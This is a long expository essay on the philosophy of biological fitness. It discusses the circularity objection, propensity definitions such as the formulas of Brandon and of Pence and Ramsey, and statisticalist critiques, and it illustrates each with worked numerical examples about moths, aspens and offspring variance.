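A biologist also has to decide which conditions belong to the environment. Suppose shallow-rooted plants multiply by 1.2 in an ordinary year and deep-rooted plants by 1.1. Every twentieth year, a drought kills 90 per cent of the shallow-rooted plants and 20 per cent of the deep-rooted ones. After nineteen ordinary years, each original shallow-rooted plant has about 32 descendants and each deep-rooted one about 6. After the drought, the figures are 3.2 and 4.9. Which design is better depends on whether the biologist counts the drought as part of the environment.

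Abrams (2009), in *What determines biological fitness*, calls this the problem of the reference environment and proposes two solutions for different purposes. One specifies the overall environment for selection among the types present in a population over a stated period. The other specifies the environment that affects whether types go extinct, which matters more for some kinds of long-term evolution. Both seem reasonable, as long as the biologist chooses the period and purpose before seeing the result. If she includes the drought only because the deep-rooted plants won, the fitness judgement becomes a same-outcome measure.

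### What makes something a problem

The most serious objection to the definition is that "problem" may be a disguised reference to reproduction. The Encyclopedia argues that the term is vague if used as a metaphor, and that if it is taken literally, every design problem is a problem only relative to the goal of leaving more descendants. Rosenberg and McShea's polar bear example, which De Cesare discusses, seems to confirm this. The bear's thick coat is good for insulation, and insulation is good for survival and reproduction, which serve no further goal.

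The objection is right about the meaning of "fitness". But we can measure how well something works without observing the outcome that makes it matter. Brakes matter because cars crash, but engineers can test them by measuring stopping distances. Cold is a problem for bears because it can kill them, but a physiologist can measure heat loss through fur without waiting for any bears to die. We can therefore have evidence that a particular coat is good without observing survival, even though the concept of a good coat depends on it.

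This reply works less well for traits that help an animal to mate. An engineer who looked only at flight and predators would call a peacock's tail a poor design. To understand its purpose, he has to know that peahens choose among males and count attracting a mate as one of the problems. He can still test, before any chicks hatch, which tails peahens prefer, but only a theory about reproduction would lead him to run that test.

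Biologists can also go wrong by starting from a trait and looking for a problem for it to solve. Three years after Gould replied to Bethell, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised evolutionists for telling speculative stories about what traits are for and neglecting other explanations, such as chance or a developmental link to another trait that selection favoured. A design problem invented to fit a trait provides no independent evidence of fitness. Darwin's Madeira explanation is less open to this objection because he could compare islands with different exposure to the wind.

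### Aspens and termites

If every design problem is ultimately about some outcome, that outcome might not have to be reproduction. Several biologists and philosophers have proposed other outcomes, largely because offspring are hard to count in many kinds of living things.

*Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings* describes the quaking aspen, for example, as a long-lived clonal species, in which many genetically identical stems grow from one root system. In the Rocky Mountains aspens very rarely start from seed, and most of today's clones probably took root hundreds or thousands of years ago. If a clone sends up a thousand stems, a biologist could count them as a thousand offspring or only as growth, and the clone's fitness differs greatly depending on that choice.

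An organism can also persist while becoming less able to reproduce sexually. In *Clonal dynamics in western North American aspen (Populus tremuloides)*, Mock, Rowe and colleagues (2008) note that cloning lets a plant persist much longer than any of its stems. But in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010) estimated the ages of aspen clones from genetic data and found that male sexual fitness, the ability to father seedlings, declined significantly with age.

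Colonies of more than one species, such as those some termites form with a fungus, raise a further difficulty. In a colony of one species, a biologist can try to track the success of its members' genes, but termites and fungus have no common gene pool. The Encyclopedia reports Bouchard's argument that gene counts would miss some of the colony's adaptations because these are not wholly biological. Some philosophers also think such systems can adapt as wholes without reproducing as wholes.

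### Energy or time

The biologist Leigh Van Valen wanted a theory that covered the evolution of whole communities, and he proposed energy as the common measure. He described natural selection as "expected differential expansion", meaning growth in the resources a living system controls, whether or not it takes up more ground. On his account, a community that controls more energy is fitter. For sexual species with separate generations, reproductive success is usually a good stand-in for control of energy, so biologists could keep using their existing measurements.

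Bouchard objected that this account has difficulty accounting for efficiency. Suppose one colony captures 100 units of energy a day and needs 95 to survive, while another captures 80 and needs 40. The first colony is fitter by Van Valen's measure, but if a drought halves the supply, it gets only 50 units and starves, while the second gets the 40 it needs.

An ecologist can at least measure energy intake before she knows which colony will last. But if she defines the fitter community as the one that expands its share of energy, and then uses its fitness to explain that expansion, the circularity objection applies again, with energy in place of offspring. The word "expected" in Van Valen's phrase helps only if she can estimate the expectation from something other than the expansion itself.

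In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, Bouchard (2008) chose time as the measure of fitness. He argued that ecological fitness had mostly lacked a measure of its own and that biologists had used reproductive success as a proxy. On his account, one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a stated length of time. Reproducing quickly and controlling more energy are two ways to raise that propensity.

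A claim that one lineage is fitter than another has to specify a length of time. Suppose lineage A runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, while lineage B runs a 20 per cent risk in its first year and only 0.1 per cent a year after that. A has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and B a 79 per cent chance, so A is fitter over a decade. Over a century, A's chance falls to 37 per cent and B's only to 72 per cent, so B is fitter.

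Persistence can also be too coarse a measure. In the wood with 200 moths, both colours were practically certain to survive the season, so over that period neither was fitter by Bouchard's definition. Yet the dark moths' share rose from a half to three quarters, the kind of change biologists most often use selection to explain. Measuring over a longer period may reveal the difference if the pale moths' share keeps falling until they disappear. But if birds start to overlook pale moths once they are rare, both colours may last indefinitely.

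### Selection without reproduction

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle went further in 2014 and argued that survival alone can amount to natural selection. If some things last longer than others, whatever helps them last will become more common among those that remain, even if none of them reproduces or competes. He wanted to reconcile natural selection with the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that there is only one biosphere, so it cannot have evolved by outbreeding others.

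Differences in survival alone can change the makeup of a population. Suppose a beach has 1,000 quartz pebbles and 1,000 limestone ones, and each year the sea grinds away 1 per cent of the quartz pebbles and 10 per cent of the limestone ones. After twenty years, about 818 quartz pebbles and 122 limestone ones remain, and the share of quartz has risen from 50 to 87 per cent. We can predict the direction of this change without watching the beach, because a scratch test shows that quartz is harder than limestone.

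But there are fewer quartz pebbles than at the start, and they are no better at resisting the sea. *Natural Selection beyond Life* (Charlat, Ariew and colleagues, 2021), a report on a workshop of biologists, physicists, chemists and philosophers, explains why reproduction matters here. Charlat and colleagues accept that lasting differences in survival change the makeup of a population, and that one may equate fitness with stability for things that don't reproduce. Reproduction, however, makes the sorting far more effective and allows improvements to accumulate. If a useful change turns up once in a million individuals, a single durable object that has one will probably never acquire a second, whereas an organism whose change has spread to a million descendants has a good chance that one of them will. Charlat and colleagues therefore treat reproduction as necessary for cumulative evolution,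 even if selection in the broadest sense can occur without it.

Doolittle's proposal is harder to test on the biosphere than on pebbles, because there is no second Earth for comparison and we already know that this one has lasted. To show that a feature of the biosphere is stabilising, a scientist needs evidence from chemistry or climate physics that it would dampen a disturbance.

If fitness is measured by survival, the word "survival" appears on both sides of "survival of the fittest", so whether the explanation is circular depends on how future survival is estimated. A botanist reasons in a circle if she infers from an aspen clone's great age that it is good at persisting, and then explains its age by that ability. Predicting from its age that it will outlast a younger neighbour is not circular, but the prediction may be wrong, especially if clones deteriorate as they get older. If she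 measures how deep its roots lie, how far the heat of a fire reaches into the soil and how quickly surviving roots send up new stems, she can explain in advance why it should survive the next fire.

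## Fitness as a propensity to leave offspring

The most widely accepted answer to the circularity objection keeps reproduction in the definition of fitness, but replaces the offspring an organism leaves with the offspring it is disposed to leave. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, trace this propensity interpretation to two papers, one by Robert Brandon in 1978 and one by Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. (Mills later published under the name Finsen.)

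### The twins and the salt

Mills and Beatty used an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven (1959). Identical twins stand together in a forest. Lightning kills one before it has any young, and the other goes on to have several. Their realised fitness differs greatly because one was unlucky, but on the propensity view they were equally fit, since they had the same bodies and lived in the same place.

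Mills and Beatty compared fitness with solubility. A grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because its structure would make it dissolve there. Likewise, the dead twin had good prospects of reproducing, though it left no offspring.

Mills and Beatty defined the fitness of an organism in an environment as its expected number of descendants, and the fitness of a type as the average fitness of its members. Brandon, who called the property "adaptedness", used the same kind of average:

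*A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ*

Here *O* is the organism, *E* its environment, each *Qᵢ* a possible number of offspring and *P(Qᵢ)* the probability of that number.

On this definition, the fitter of two organisms can be likely to leave fewer offspring. Suppose *x* always leaves 2, while *y* has a 60 per cent chance of leaving 3 and a 40 per cent chance of leaving none. The expected numbers are 2 and 1.8, so *x* is fitter, but *y* will leave more offspring 60 per cent of the time. In larger groups, the fitter type usually leaves more. With a hundred of each, the *x*s leave 200 offspring and the *y*s leave an average of 180, and the *y*s leave more than the *x*s only about one time in eleven.

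The principle of natural selection is therefore false of *x* and *y*, so it is not a truism when fitness is defined as expected number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a different definition to the founders of the view, on which one is fitter than the other if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. That definition would make *y* fitter, and it would make the principle true by definition, since "probably leaves more" would appear on both sides. Expected number is the better choice for anyone worried about circularity.

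Whether the twins are equally fit depends on how finely we describe their circumstances. If the description includes the path of the lightning, one twin had no chance of surviving. Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, distinguishes the fitness of a type from the fitness of an individual in its exact surroundings. Individual fitness in this sense may differ even between clones. To call the twins equally fit, we have to average over the places where either might have been standing. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, thinks biologists need not decide whether the twins are equally fit, because the theory of natural selection is fundamentally about the fitness of traits. The twins share all their heritable traits, so the lightning did not favour one such trait over another.

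### Does solubility explain dissolving?

Lange and Rosenberg's complaint about the dormitive virtue also applies to propensities. If "fit" means "disposed to leave many offspring", then citing fitness to explain a large family looks like citing opium's power to cause sleep to explain why it causes sleep. The Encyclopedia replies that "magnetic" and "fragile" are useful in explanations even though we define them partly by their effects, and that it is unreasonable to demand that explanatory terms always be defined separately from their effects.

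The reply is correct but incomplete. "The salt dissolved because it is soluble" rules out some other explanations, such as that someone had poured in acid. "The dark moths left more offspring because they were fitter" similarly rules out luck. That claim could be false, and if it is true, dark moths should usually leave more offspring when the same conditions return. But neither explanation identifies the underlying cause. A chemist would have to add that water molecules pull apart the charged particles of the crystal, and a biologist that birds have more trouble seeing dark moths on dark bark.

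Measurements of fitness also generalize less well than measurements of salt's solubility. All table salt has the same structure, so a chemist can test one spoonful and apply the result to every other. Handbooks list the result, which is about 360 grams per litre of water at room temperature. They can't list fitness in the same way, because it may depend on wings in a moth and legs in a zebra, and either trait may lose its value when the surroundings change. A biologist usually needs to know the physical basis of a fitness estimate to apply it to a new place, whereas a cook can rely on the solubility of salt without knowing any chemistry.

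In *Fitness As a Function*, Byerly argues that propensity accounts miss what gives the theory its empirical content and explanatory power. He thinks they fail to distinguish the rate at which a genotype actually increases from the adaptedness of organisms, which is what Darwin and most others meant by fitness.

Biologists distinguish in practice between a count of offspring and the tendency behind it. Abrams describes a study in which Byars and colleagues recorded how many children women in one population had over their lifetimes, then estimated how reproductive success varied with traits such as height and cholesterol level. They were using measurements to estimate an underlying fact about the population that nobody can observe directly. Abrams thinks an underlying difference of this kind could cause evolution, but a statistic that only summarises the records could not. His distinction makes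 sense of the claim that fitness is a cause. But the estimate still comes from counting children, so it is better suited to predicting the next generation than to explaining why these women had as many children as they did.

### Good years and bad years

A propensity is a set of probabilities, but the founders of the view reduced it to one number, the average. Brandon, one of those founders, later gave an example in which the average fails to measure fitness. Each year, every member of type A leaves 2 offspring and then dies. Every member of type B leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years. Both types average 2 offspring a year.

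After ten generations, a single A has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, descendants, and a single B has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 × ... = 3⁵, or 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 512 for A, which is the total after nine generations.)

B falls behind because populations grow by multiplication. Two ordinary years multiply A by 4, while a bad year and a good year together multiply B by 3. The geometric mean is the constant yearly factor that would produce the same total growth. For B it is the square root of 1 × 3, about 1.73, which over ten years gives the 243 descendants. When the variation is modest, the geometric mean is roughly the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. B's mean is 2 and its variance is 1, so this approximation gives 2 − 1/4, or 1.75.

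If good and bad years come at random, each with a probability of one half, the ordinary average becomes more misleading. B's expected number of descendants after ten years is then 1,024, the same as A's. But B needs at least seven good years out of ten to beat A, which happens only 17 per cent of the time. A few histories with long runs of good years raise the expected number. Ten in a row would leave 59,049 descendants, but the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. Over a century, B overtakes A in only about three histories out of a thousand, although the expected totals remain equal.

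Now suppose that each B has its own luck, so that every individual independently has an even chance of leaving 1 or 3. Of a thousand Bs, about 500 will leave 1 and 500 will leave 3, for a total close to 2,000. The same happens the next year, and after ten generations there will be about 1,024,000 Bs, give or take 2 or 3 per cent. B keeps up with A because the lucky and unlucky individuals balance out within each generation. When the whole type has a bad year together, nobody is left to make up for it. (How closely independent luck balances out depends on population size, which can even reverse an advantage.)

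The Encyclopedia says that B loses in the same way if its offspring numbers vary by place, but this doesn't follow. If half of the Bs live in each kind of place every generation, they average 2 offspring each per year and keep up with A. If one B starts in each place and their young never move, the Bs in the good place triple every generation and soon outnumber the As.

Each B has an even chance of leaving 1 or 3 offspring, whether or not it shares its luck with the rest of its type. Sharing luck changes only whether the other Bs do badly at the same time. The probabilities for one organism's offspring therefore can't determine which type will spread, even when averaged over the type.

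### Beatty and Finsen turn critics

Beatty and Finsen raised problems like these against their own proposal in 1989, ten years after Mills and Beatty put it forward. Besides variance, they pointed to skew, which measures how lopsided a set of probabilities is. The table below compares four types whose members all share the same good and bad years. The numbers for C and D are invented.

| Type | Offspring per head | Mean | Variance | Descendants per founder after ten years |
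|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 every year | 2 | 0 | 1,024 |
| B | 1 and 3 in alternate years | 2 | 1 | 243 |
| C | 1.5 in four years out of five, 4 in the fifth | 2 | 1 | about 410 |
| D | 2.5 in four years out of five, none in the fifth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B, C and D have the same mean and variance, but C does better than B because its unusual years are good. D leads all the others after four years but goes extinct in the fifth.

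Beatty and Finsen also asked why fitness should cover only one generation. Pence and Ramsey's example is a "grandchildless" mutation in some fruit flies, which leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile. Counting grandchildren would solve this case, but other species have mutations that lead to sterility only after dozens of generations. A milder problem is that a pair of birds may hatch so many chicks that each gets too little food and they all die, whereas a smaller brood would have lived.

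The timing of reproduction also affects fitness, and the right correction for it depends on whether the population is growing. Suppose two organisms each leave 2 offspring, but one breeds at age one and the other at age two. If their descendants do the same, after ten years the early breeder will have 1,024 descendants and the late breeder 32. Pence and Ramsey conclude that early breeders are fitter, other things being equal. That is true in a growing population, but in a shrinking one the late breeders do better. If each organism leaves an average of half an offspring, a thousand early breeders will have about one descendant left after ten years, and a thousand late breeders about 31.

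### Brandon's correction term

Brandon revised his formula in 1990 by subtracting a correction:

*A\*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)*

The sum is the expected number of offspring, and σ² is the variance in offspring number. Brandon described *f* as some function of the variance and the pattern of variation. He called it a "dummy function" because a biologist can specify its form only after working out the details of the case. For type B in shared good and bad years, *f* has to be about 0.27 to reduce the expected number of 2 to the geometric mean of 1.73. If the population is large and each B's luck is independent, *f* has to be close to zero. Although B, C and D have the same variance, *f* has to be about 0.17 for C and 2 for D.

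The Encyclopedia objects that a formula with an unspecified part is a set of different ways to measure fitness, not a definition of it. It also questions whether anyone could list everything that belongs in *f*, which would have to account for skew and for the finding that greater variance is sometimes an advantage when mean fitness is low. Organisms also evolve strategies against one another's ways of reproducing, and each new strategy might require a new term. Pence and Ramsey add that even a perfect correction for variance and skew would leave out delayed sterility and the timing of reproduction.

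Brandon's formula leaves the choice of *f* to the biologist, and whether the circularity objection applies depends on how she makes it. If she works out *f* from weather records before counting any plants or animals, the result can be wrong. But if she sees that B lost and then chooses an *f* that makes B less fit, she is measuring fitness by the same outcome it is supposed to explain.

Pence and Ramsey defend the propensity view mainly by arguing that these examples refute only its mathematics. An engineer's bad formula for the strength of bridges doesn't show that bridges have no strength. A defender could simply treat fitness as the whole set of probabilities and leave the numbers to biologists. Pence and Ramsey think a general formula is still worth finding, because philosophers want to know what all cases of natural selection have in common, and because a working formula would show that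 the propensity view is coherent.

One alternative is to describe selection without using the word "fitness", as the philosopher Roberta Millstein has done. In her account, selection is a process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to differences in reproductive success. Pence and Ramsey reply that every mammal has its own pattern of hair follicles. Hair may affect survival, but it doesn't follow that selection is at work between every two mammals whose follicles differ. Biologists also have to say how relevant a difference is, and in Pence and Ramsey's view that amounts to measuring fitness. This reply is fair if biologists want to know how strong selection is, but less convincing if they only want to know whether birds overlook dark moths, which they can find out without giving fitness a number.

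### A growth rate over all possible futures

Pence and Ramsey's own formula starts from everything that could happen to an organism's descendants. It can be written as

*F = exp( lim (1/t) × E[ln N(t)] )*, where the limit is taken as *t* grows without end.

- *N(t)* is the number of descendants alive at time *t* in one possible future.
- *ln N(t)* is the natural logarithm of that number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they suit populations that grow by multiplying.
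- *E[ ]* averages the logarithm over all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.
- Dividing by *t* gives the average growth per unit of time, and the limit extends this over an unending future.
- *exp* undoes the logarithm, so that *F* is the factor by which the descendants multiply per unit of time.

For type A, *N(t)* is 2 to the power *t*. Its logarithm is *t* × ln 2, and dividing by *t* leaves ln 2, so *F* is 2. If all type B individuals share good and bad years, which occur at random, each year adds ln 1 or ln 3 with equal probability. The average is 0.549 a year, so *F* is 1.73, the geometric mean of 1 and 3. If each B instead has good and bad years independently, the number of descendants eventually doubles each year, and *F* is 2. The formula gives the right answer in both cases because it uses the total number of descendants, which depends on whether their bad years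 coincide.

It deals with the other counterexamples in the same way. It measures time in years or days instead of generations, so the early breeder has an *F* of 2 and the late breeder has an *F* of 1.41. A mutation that causes sterility after thirty generations leaves no descendants in the long run, however many offspring its first bearer has.

The formula also holds only under certain conditions. If the numbers fluctuate too wildly, the average may never settle on a value. According to the Encyclopedia, Pence and Ramsey assume, among other things, that selection depends on population density, that a population dies out below some minimum size, and that its numbers do not change chaotically. They regard these assumptions as biologically reasonable. They also show that mathematical biologists had independently derived a general version of the same equation.

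### One certain offspring, or none or two

Brandon's original formula gives a fitness of 1 both to an organism that is certain to leave exactly 1 offspring and to one that has an even chance of leaving none or 2. If descendants inherit their ancestor's prospects, the first organism's line always has one living member, so ln *N(t)* = ln 1 = 0 and *F* is 1.

The gambler's line has a 50 per cent chance of ending after one generation. To survive two, the gambler must have 2 offspring and at least one of them must reproduce, so the chance that the line has ended rises to 62.5 per cent. It reaches 86 per cent after ten generations and about 98 per cent after a hundred. The expected number of descendants stays at 1 because the few surviving lines grow, with the 14 per cent that survive ten generations having about 7 members each. In the long run extinction is certain. The Encyclopedia reports that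 Pence and Ramsey's account therefore makes the organism that is certain to have one offspring fitter.

That verdict is sensible, but the formula needs a rule for extinct lines. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so without such a rule, including an extinct line makes the average minus infinity and *F* becomes 0 after the first generation, long before extinction is certain. The same would happen to an organism with a one in a million chance of dying childless and otherwise excellent prospects. Since every real organism has some chance of dying childless, *F* would be 0 for all of them.

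Averaging over only the lines that survive would undo the result. The gambler's surviving lines grow by roughly the same amount each generation instead of by a constant factor, so their proportional growth per generation approaches zero over an unlimited time. Their *F* would be 1, the same as that of the organism with one certain offspring. So the ranking depends on how one treats extinction as well as on the long-run average.

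### How long is the long run?

The ageing Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, so no lineage here has an unlimited future. If extinction is certain for every lineage, *F* is 0 for all of them and doesn't distinguish a healthy rabbit from a sterile one. Limited space causes a similar problem. If a wood can hold only 1,000 moths, no lineage can keep multiplying, and the logarithm of at most 1,000 divided by an ever larger *t* approaches zero. *F* would therefore be 1 for a type that held steady at 900 moths forever and also for one that held steady at 100.

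Defenders can reply that the unlimited future is an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. Biologists who study whether a new mutant can invade a population use similar long-run growth rates, and they avoid the problem of limited space by calculating how the mutant would grow while rare. This is a good reply, but the useful growth rate then comes from an imagined situation that the biologist has to choose.

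Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a version of the propensity view that covers a limited period. She defines fitness as a probabilistic ability, based on heritable physical traits, to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population for a specified number of generations. A limit of ten generations, for example, excludes the eventual death of the Sun from the calculation. But it also excludes sterility that appears in the thirtieth generation, and the fitter of two types over a short period may be the less fit over a long one. These limitations are acceptable if a biologist states the period in advance. The definition is also well suited to answering the circularity objection because it refers to physical traits, which a biologist can examine before the organisms reproduce.

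Measuring *F* is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible descendants of a moth, let alone attach a probability to each future. Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024) report in *Evolvability* that Pence and Ramsey reply that inaccurate measurement is a problem for fitness in general, and that defining something is separate from finding a practical way to measure it. Pence and Ramsey also show that biologists' standard measures, such as the ordinary and geometric means, follow from *F* in suitable circumstances, so *F* is useful for checking which simple measure applies to a case. For the 200 moths in the wood, however, a biologist would still have to estimate survival from colour, bark and birds, and *F* would add little to that estimate.

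### Descendants with wings

Bourrat and colleagues accept *F* as a measure of long-term success but doubt that it measures how well an organism suits its environment. Their example is an ancient aquatic animal, some of whose possible descendants have wings and live on land. Those descendants' success counts towards the animal's *F*, though it does not show how well the animal swam. Pence and Ramsey do not see this as a problem, because they hold that an organism's fitness depends on whether later creatures are its descendants, however different they look.

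Bourrat and colleagues propose dividing *F* into four parts, according to whether the descendants are of the same type as the ancestor and whether they live in the same environment.

- *Adaptedness* covers descendants of the same type in the same environment, such as dark moths in a wood that stays sooty.
- *Robustness* covers the same type in a new environment. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, has changed little since the time of the dinosaurs, while a closely related and similar species died out. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that the tuatara's ancestor may have been a generalist, able to cope with changes that its relative could not survive.
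- *Evolvability in the same environment* covers descendants of a new type. Suppose a disease threatens two snakes, one that reproduces sexually and one that does not. Useful mutations arise equally often in both lines, but sexual reproduction can combine mutations from two parents in one offspring, so the sexual line is more likely to become resistant.
- *Evolvability in a new environment* covers descendants that differ from the ancestor and also live in different conditions. Two long-furred bears are equally suited to the cold, but one could have short-furred descendants without harmful side effects and the other could not. If the climate warms, the first bear's line will probably do better.

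In all but the moth example, the two organisms begin equally well adapted but have different values of *F*. Evolvability, the capacity to produce new heritable variation, therefore accounts for the difference between an organism's present prospects and its line's long-term success. Bourrat and colleagues use this to explain sexual reproduction, which has immediate disadvantages, such as the resources used to produce males, but helps a line respond to changing conditions. They also cite experiments in which bacteria became better adapted but lost some of their capacity to adapt further.

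The boundaries between the four parts depend on a biologist's choices. If she defines the bear's type as "long-furred", short-furred descendants count toward evolvability, but if she defines it as "a bear that can have either kind of fur", they count toward robustness. Bourrat and colleagues accept that researchers in different fields may draw these lines differently. The total doesn't change, but an explanation based on evolvability may become one based on robustness.

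The additional parts can also make the explanation circular again, if someone calls the tuatara's ancestor a generalist only because its line survived. Fossil teeth showing a varied diet would be independent evidence. The example of the sexual snake is less open to this objection, because geneticists can show how sex combines mutations without waiting to see which snakes die out.

Members of one population usually have much the same capacity to evolve, as Bourrat and colleagues point out, so differences in evolvability are easier to see between species. Adaptedness may be enough to explain why dark moths replace pale ones over a few summers, but it probably isn't enough to explain why one group of reptiles outlasted another by a hundred million years.

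## Fitness as a statistical summary that causes nothing

On the propensity view, fitness is a property of an organism or a type that helps cause it to have offspring. Philosophers called statisticalists deny this. They accept that biologists can predict evolution from fitness, but they think it is like the growth rate of a savings account, which describes the account's growth without causing it. *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, 2017) argues that models of population change specify statistical quantities that explain, predict and measure the change without identifying its causes.

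If the statisticalists are right, the circularity charge fails because its first premise, that biologists offer fitness as a cause of success, is false. But people who say that dark moths spread because they were fitter usually mean to name a cause, so the statisticalists need to explain how else to interpret that sentence.

### The savings account

Matthen and Ariew use the term "predictive fitness" for the expected rate at which a type increases relative to others. They illustrate it with an investor who puts $100 into each of two funds. One grows by 6 per cent a year and the other by 2, so her total starts out growing at 4 per cent. After one year the funds hold $106 and $102, and the overall rate has risen to 4.04 per cent. After 39 years they hold about $970 and $216, and the rate is nearly 5.3 per cent. The faster fund comes to hold most of her money, much as a fitter type comes to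 make up most of a population, but no force moves money towards it. Profits and dividends make each fund grow, and the change in their shares follows arithmetically from their different growth rates.

Matthen and Ariew regard natural selection as the running total of births, deaths and matings in a population. They compare it with the warming of a pot of water. Heat flows steadily from the stove into the water overall, but the molecules move in a disorderly way, and many small transfers of energy go from cooler patches to warmer ones. Physicists predict the overall trend from the statistics of very large numbers of molecules.

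The comparison doesn't obviously support their conclusion. Temperature is also a statistic, since no single molecule has one, but a cook who turns down the stove changes what happens to the egg, and most people would say that hot water hardens it. Matthen and Ariew concede that predictive fitness may count as a probabilistic cause, and deny only that it is a cause in the sense that applies to fundamental physical processes. The claim that fitness causes nothing is therefore stronger than the one they made in 2002.

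They also deny that anyone can divide an actual history between selection and drift. Suppose a biologist gives sharp-sighted animals a 60 per cent chance of outliving weak-sighted rivals. The other 40 per cent already allows for accidents such as lightning killing a sharp-sighted animal, even though that death seems to be luck and a weak-sighted animal walking off a cliff seems to be selection. Similarly, four tosses of a fair coin are six times as likely to give two heads as four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing it explain both results, without chance as an extra influence when all four land heads.

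This seems right about the coin, but causes often lack a measurable share in a result. When a spark and dry straw start a fire together, the spark is a cause even though nobody can say what percentage of the fire it caused.

### Ten moths or a thousand

The biologist John Gillespie's work in the 1970s gave the statisticalists a different argument. It concerns variance within a generation, where each organism has its own luck. (When a whole type shares its good and bad years, the geometric mean applies instead.) Among a handful of organisms, good and bad luck often don't balance out, and this holds back the more variable type. In a population of size *N*, the value that predicts whether a type's share will rise is approximately

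*mean − variance / N*

where the mean and variance describe the number of offspring that one member of the type may have. Suppose type A has a mean of 1.01 and a variance of 0.4, and type B a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 0.1.

| Population size | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 1.0096 | 0.9999 |

The order reverses at a population size of 30. If each type starts with half the population, A's expected share after one generation is about 49.5 per cent in the population of ten and 50.2 per cent in the population of a thousand.

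Every A has the same body in both populations and the same chances of leaving no young, one or several. If fitness were a disposition of the organism, as fragility is of a vase, it would be odd for it to depend on the number of other organisms. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, which rejects this argument, illustrates it by noting that a vase doesn't become more fragile because there are more vases in the city. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers André Ariew and Zachary Ernst similarly argue that the fitness of a trait often depends on the size and structure of the population, which are not causal properties of any individual. Fitness might then be a statistical summary that supports predictions but corresponds to nothing in the organism.

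*N* appears in the formula because good luck adds less to a type's share of the young than bad luck takes away, and this effect is smaller in a larger population. Good luck adds less because the extra young also enlarge the total. Suppose five Bs always leave 50 young between them, while five As leave 30 or 70, equally often. Both types average 50. But the As' share of the young is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, in a bad season and 70/120, or 58.3 per cent, in a good one, for an average of 47.9 per cent. With 500 of each type, and if each A's luck is independent, the As might leave 4,800 or 5,200 young against the Bs' 5,000, and their average share is 49.98 per cent.

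*Much Ado About 'N'othing* concludes that fitness does not depend on population size. The growth of a type has causes, but its share also changes through dilution, because adding one individual changes the shares less when the population is already large. A biologist needs only the As' mean number of offspring to predict how many young they will leave, and the reversal appears when she asks about their share of the population.

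This solves the puzzle if fitness is defined by numbers of young. Where space is limited, though, dilution has physical effects. Suppose the wood has room for ten adults, and the young that fill the places are drawn at random from all those born. Each young moth has a 12.5 per cent chance of a place (10/80) after a bad season for the As, but only an 8.3 per cent chance (10/120) after a good one. The As have most of their young when places are hardest to get, so they average 4.8 adults and the Bs 5.2. Population size matters here because it determines how much one type's luck affects crowding for all the moths. Population size is part of an organism's circumstances, like the colour of the bark, and a propensity was always supposed to depend on circumstances as well as on the body. The reversal is good evidence that fitness can't be determined by examining an organism in isolation, but it doesn't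 show that fitness has no causes or effects.

### Walls, and lines on a map

In 2010, Denis Walsh turned the reversal into a more formal argument using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every part of a population also makes it more likely in the whole, provided that the action doesn't change how the population divides into parts. If lines drawn on a map separate a thousand moths into a hundred groups of ten, then by Gillespie's formula A is fitter in the whole wood and B is fitter in every group. No genuine cause could reverse in this way, so Walsh concluded that fitness isn't a cause.

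Otsuka and colleagues replied in 2011 that Walsh had disregarded what population size means biologically in Gillespie's model. Suppose, in the example above, that the As leave 30 young in one group and 70 in another, while the Bs leave 50 in each. The As' share averages 47.9 per cent across the two groups, but together the groups contain 100 young As and 100 young Bs. The average gives both groups equal weight although one has 80 young and the other 120. If the lines exist only on the map, all the young compete for the same places, the right *N* is a thousand, and the same type wins in the parts and in the whole. If someone builds walls along the lines and each enclosure holds ten adults, the right *N* is ten, and B wins both in the enclosures and in the wood as a whole.

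Their other objection was that Walsh had confused ordinary probability with causal probability. A falling barometer makes rain more probable in the ordinary sense, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Causal probability concerns what would happen if somebody intervened. By that standard, population size makes a real difference, since building walls, unlike drawing lines, changes which type spreads.

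### A cause that only a population can have

Another reply places the cause in the population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millstein and Stephens regard fitness and selection as population-level causes of differences in reproduction. In a wood where every moth is dark, the birds have no colours to choose between, so the proportion of dark moths can't change. If a biologist replaces half of the moths with pale ones, the proportion can change. The remaining dark moths are the same as before, but the population now varies in colour.

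*Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* makes a similar distinction. It denies that a trait's fitness represents the trait's power to promote survival and reproduction, but holds that variation in fitness causes trait frequencies to change. A statisticalist can answer that this variation acts only through birds eating particular moths. That is true, but the temperature of water also acts only through its molecules, and a cook can still use it to control how an egg turns out.

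Abrams distinguishes the underlying fitness of a type from the measured fitness used to estimate it and from fitness in a mathematical model. He agrees with the statisticalists that measured fitness causes nothing, and that fitness in a model is no more a cause than the addition of vectors is a force. He thinks only underlying fitness might be a cause. This is the probability that a type will become more common, given the population and its environment.

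His example is an annual plant with two genetic types that differ in their roots. One year the wind might happen to drop only seeds of the first type on good soil, and the next year only seeds of the second. The measured fitnesses would reverse completely, even though the roots, the soil and the usual winds had stayed the same. Selection would not have changed, so it can't consist of differences in measured fitness.

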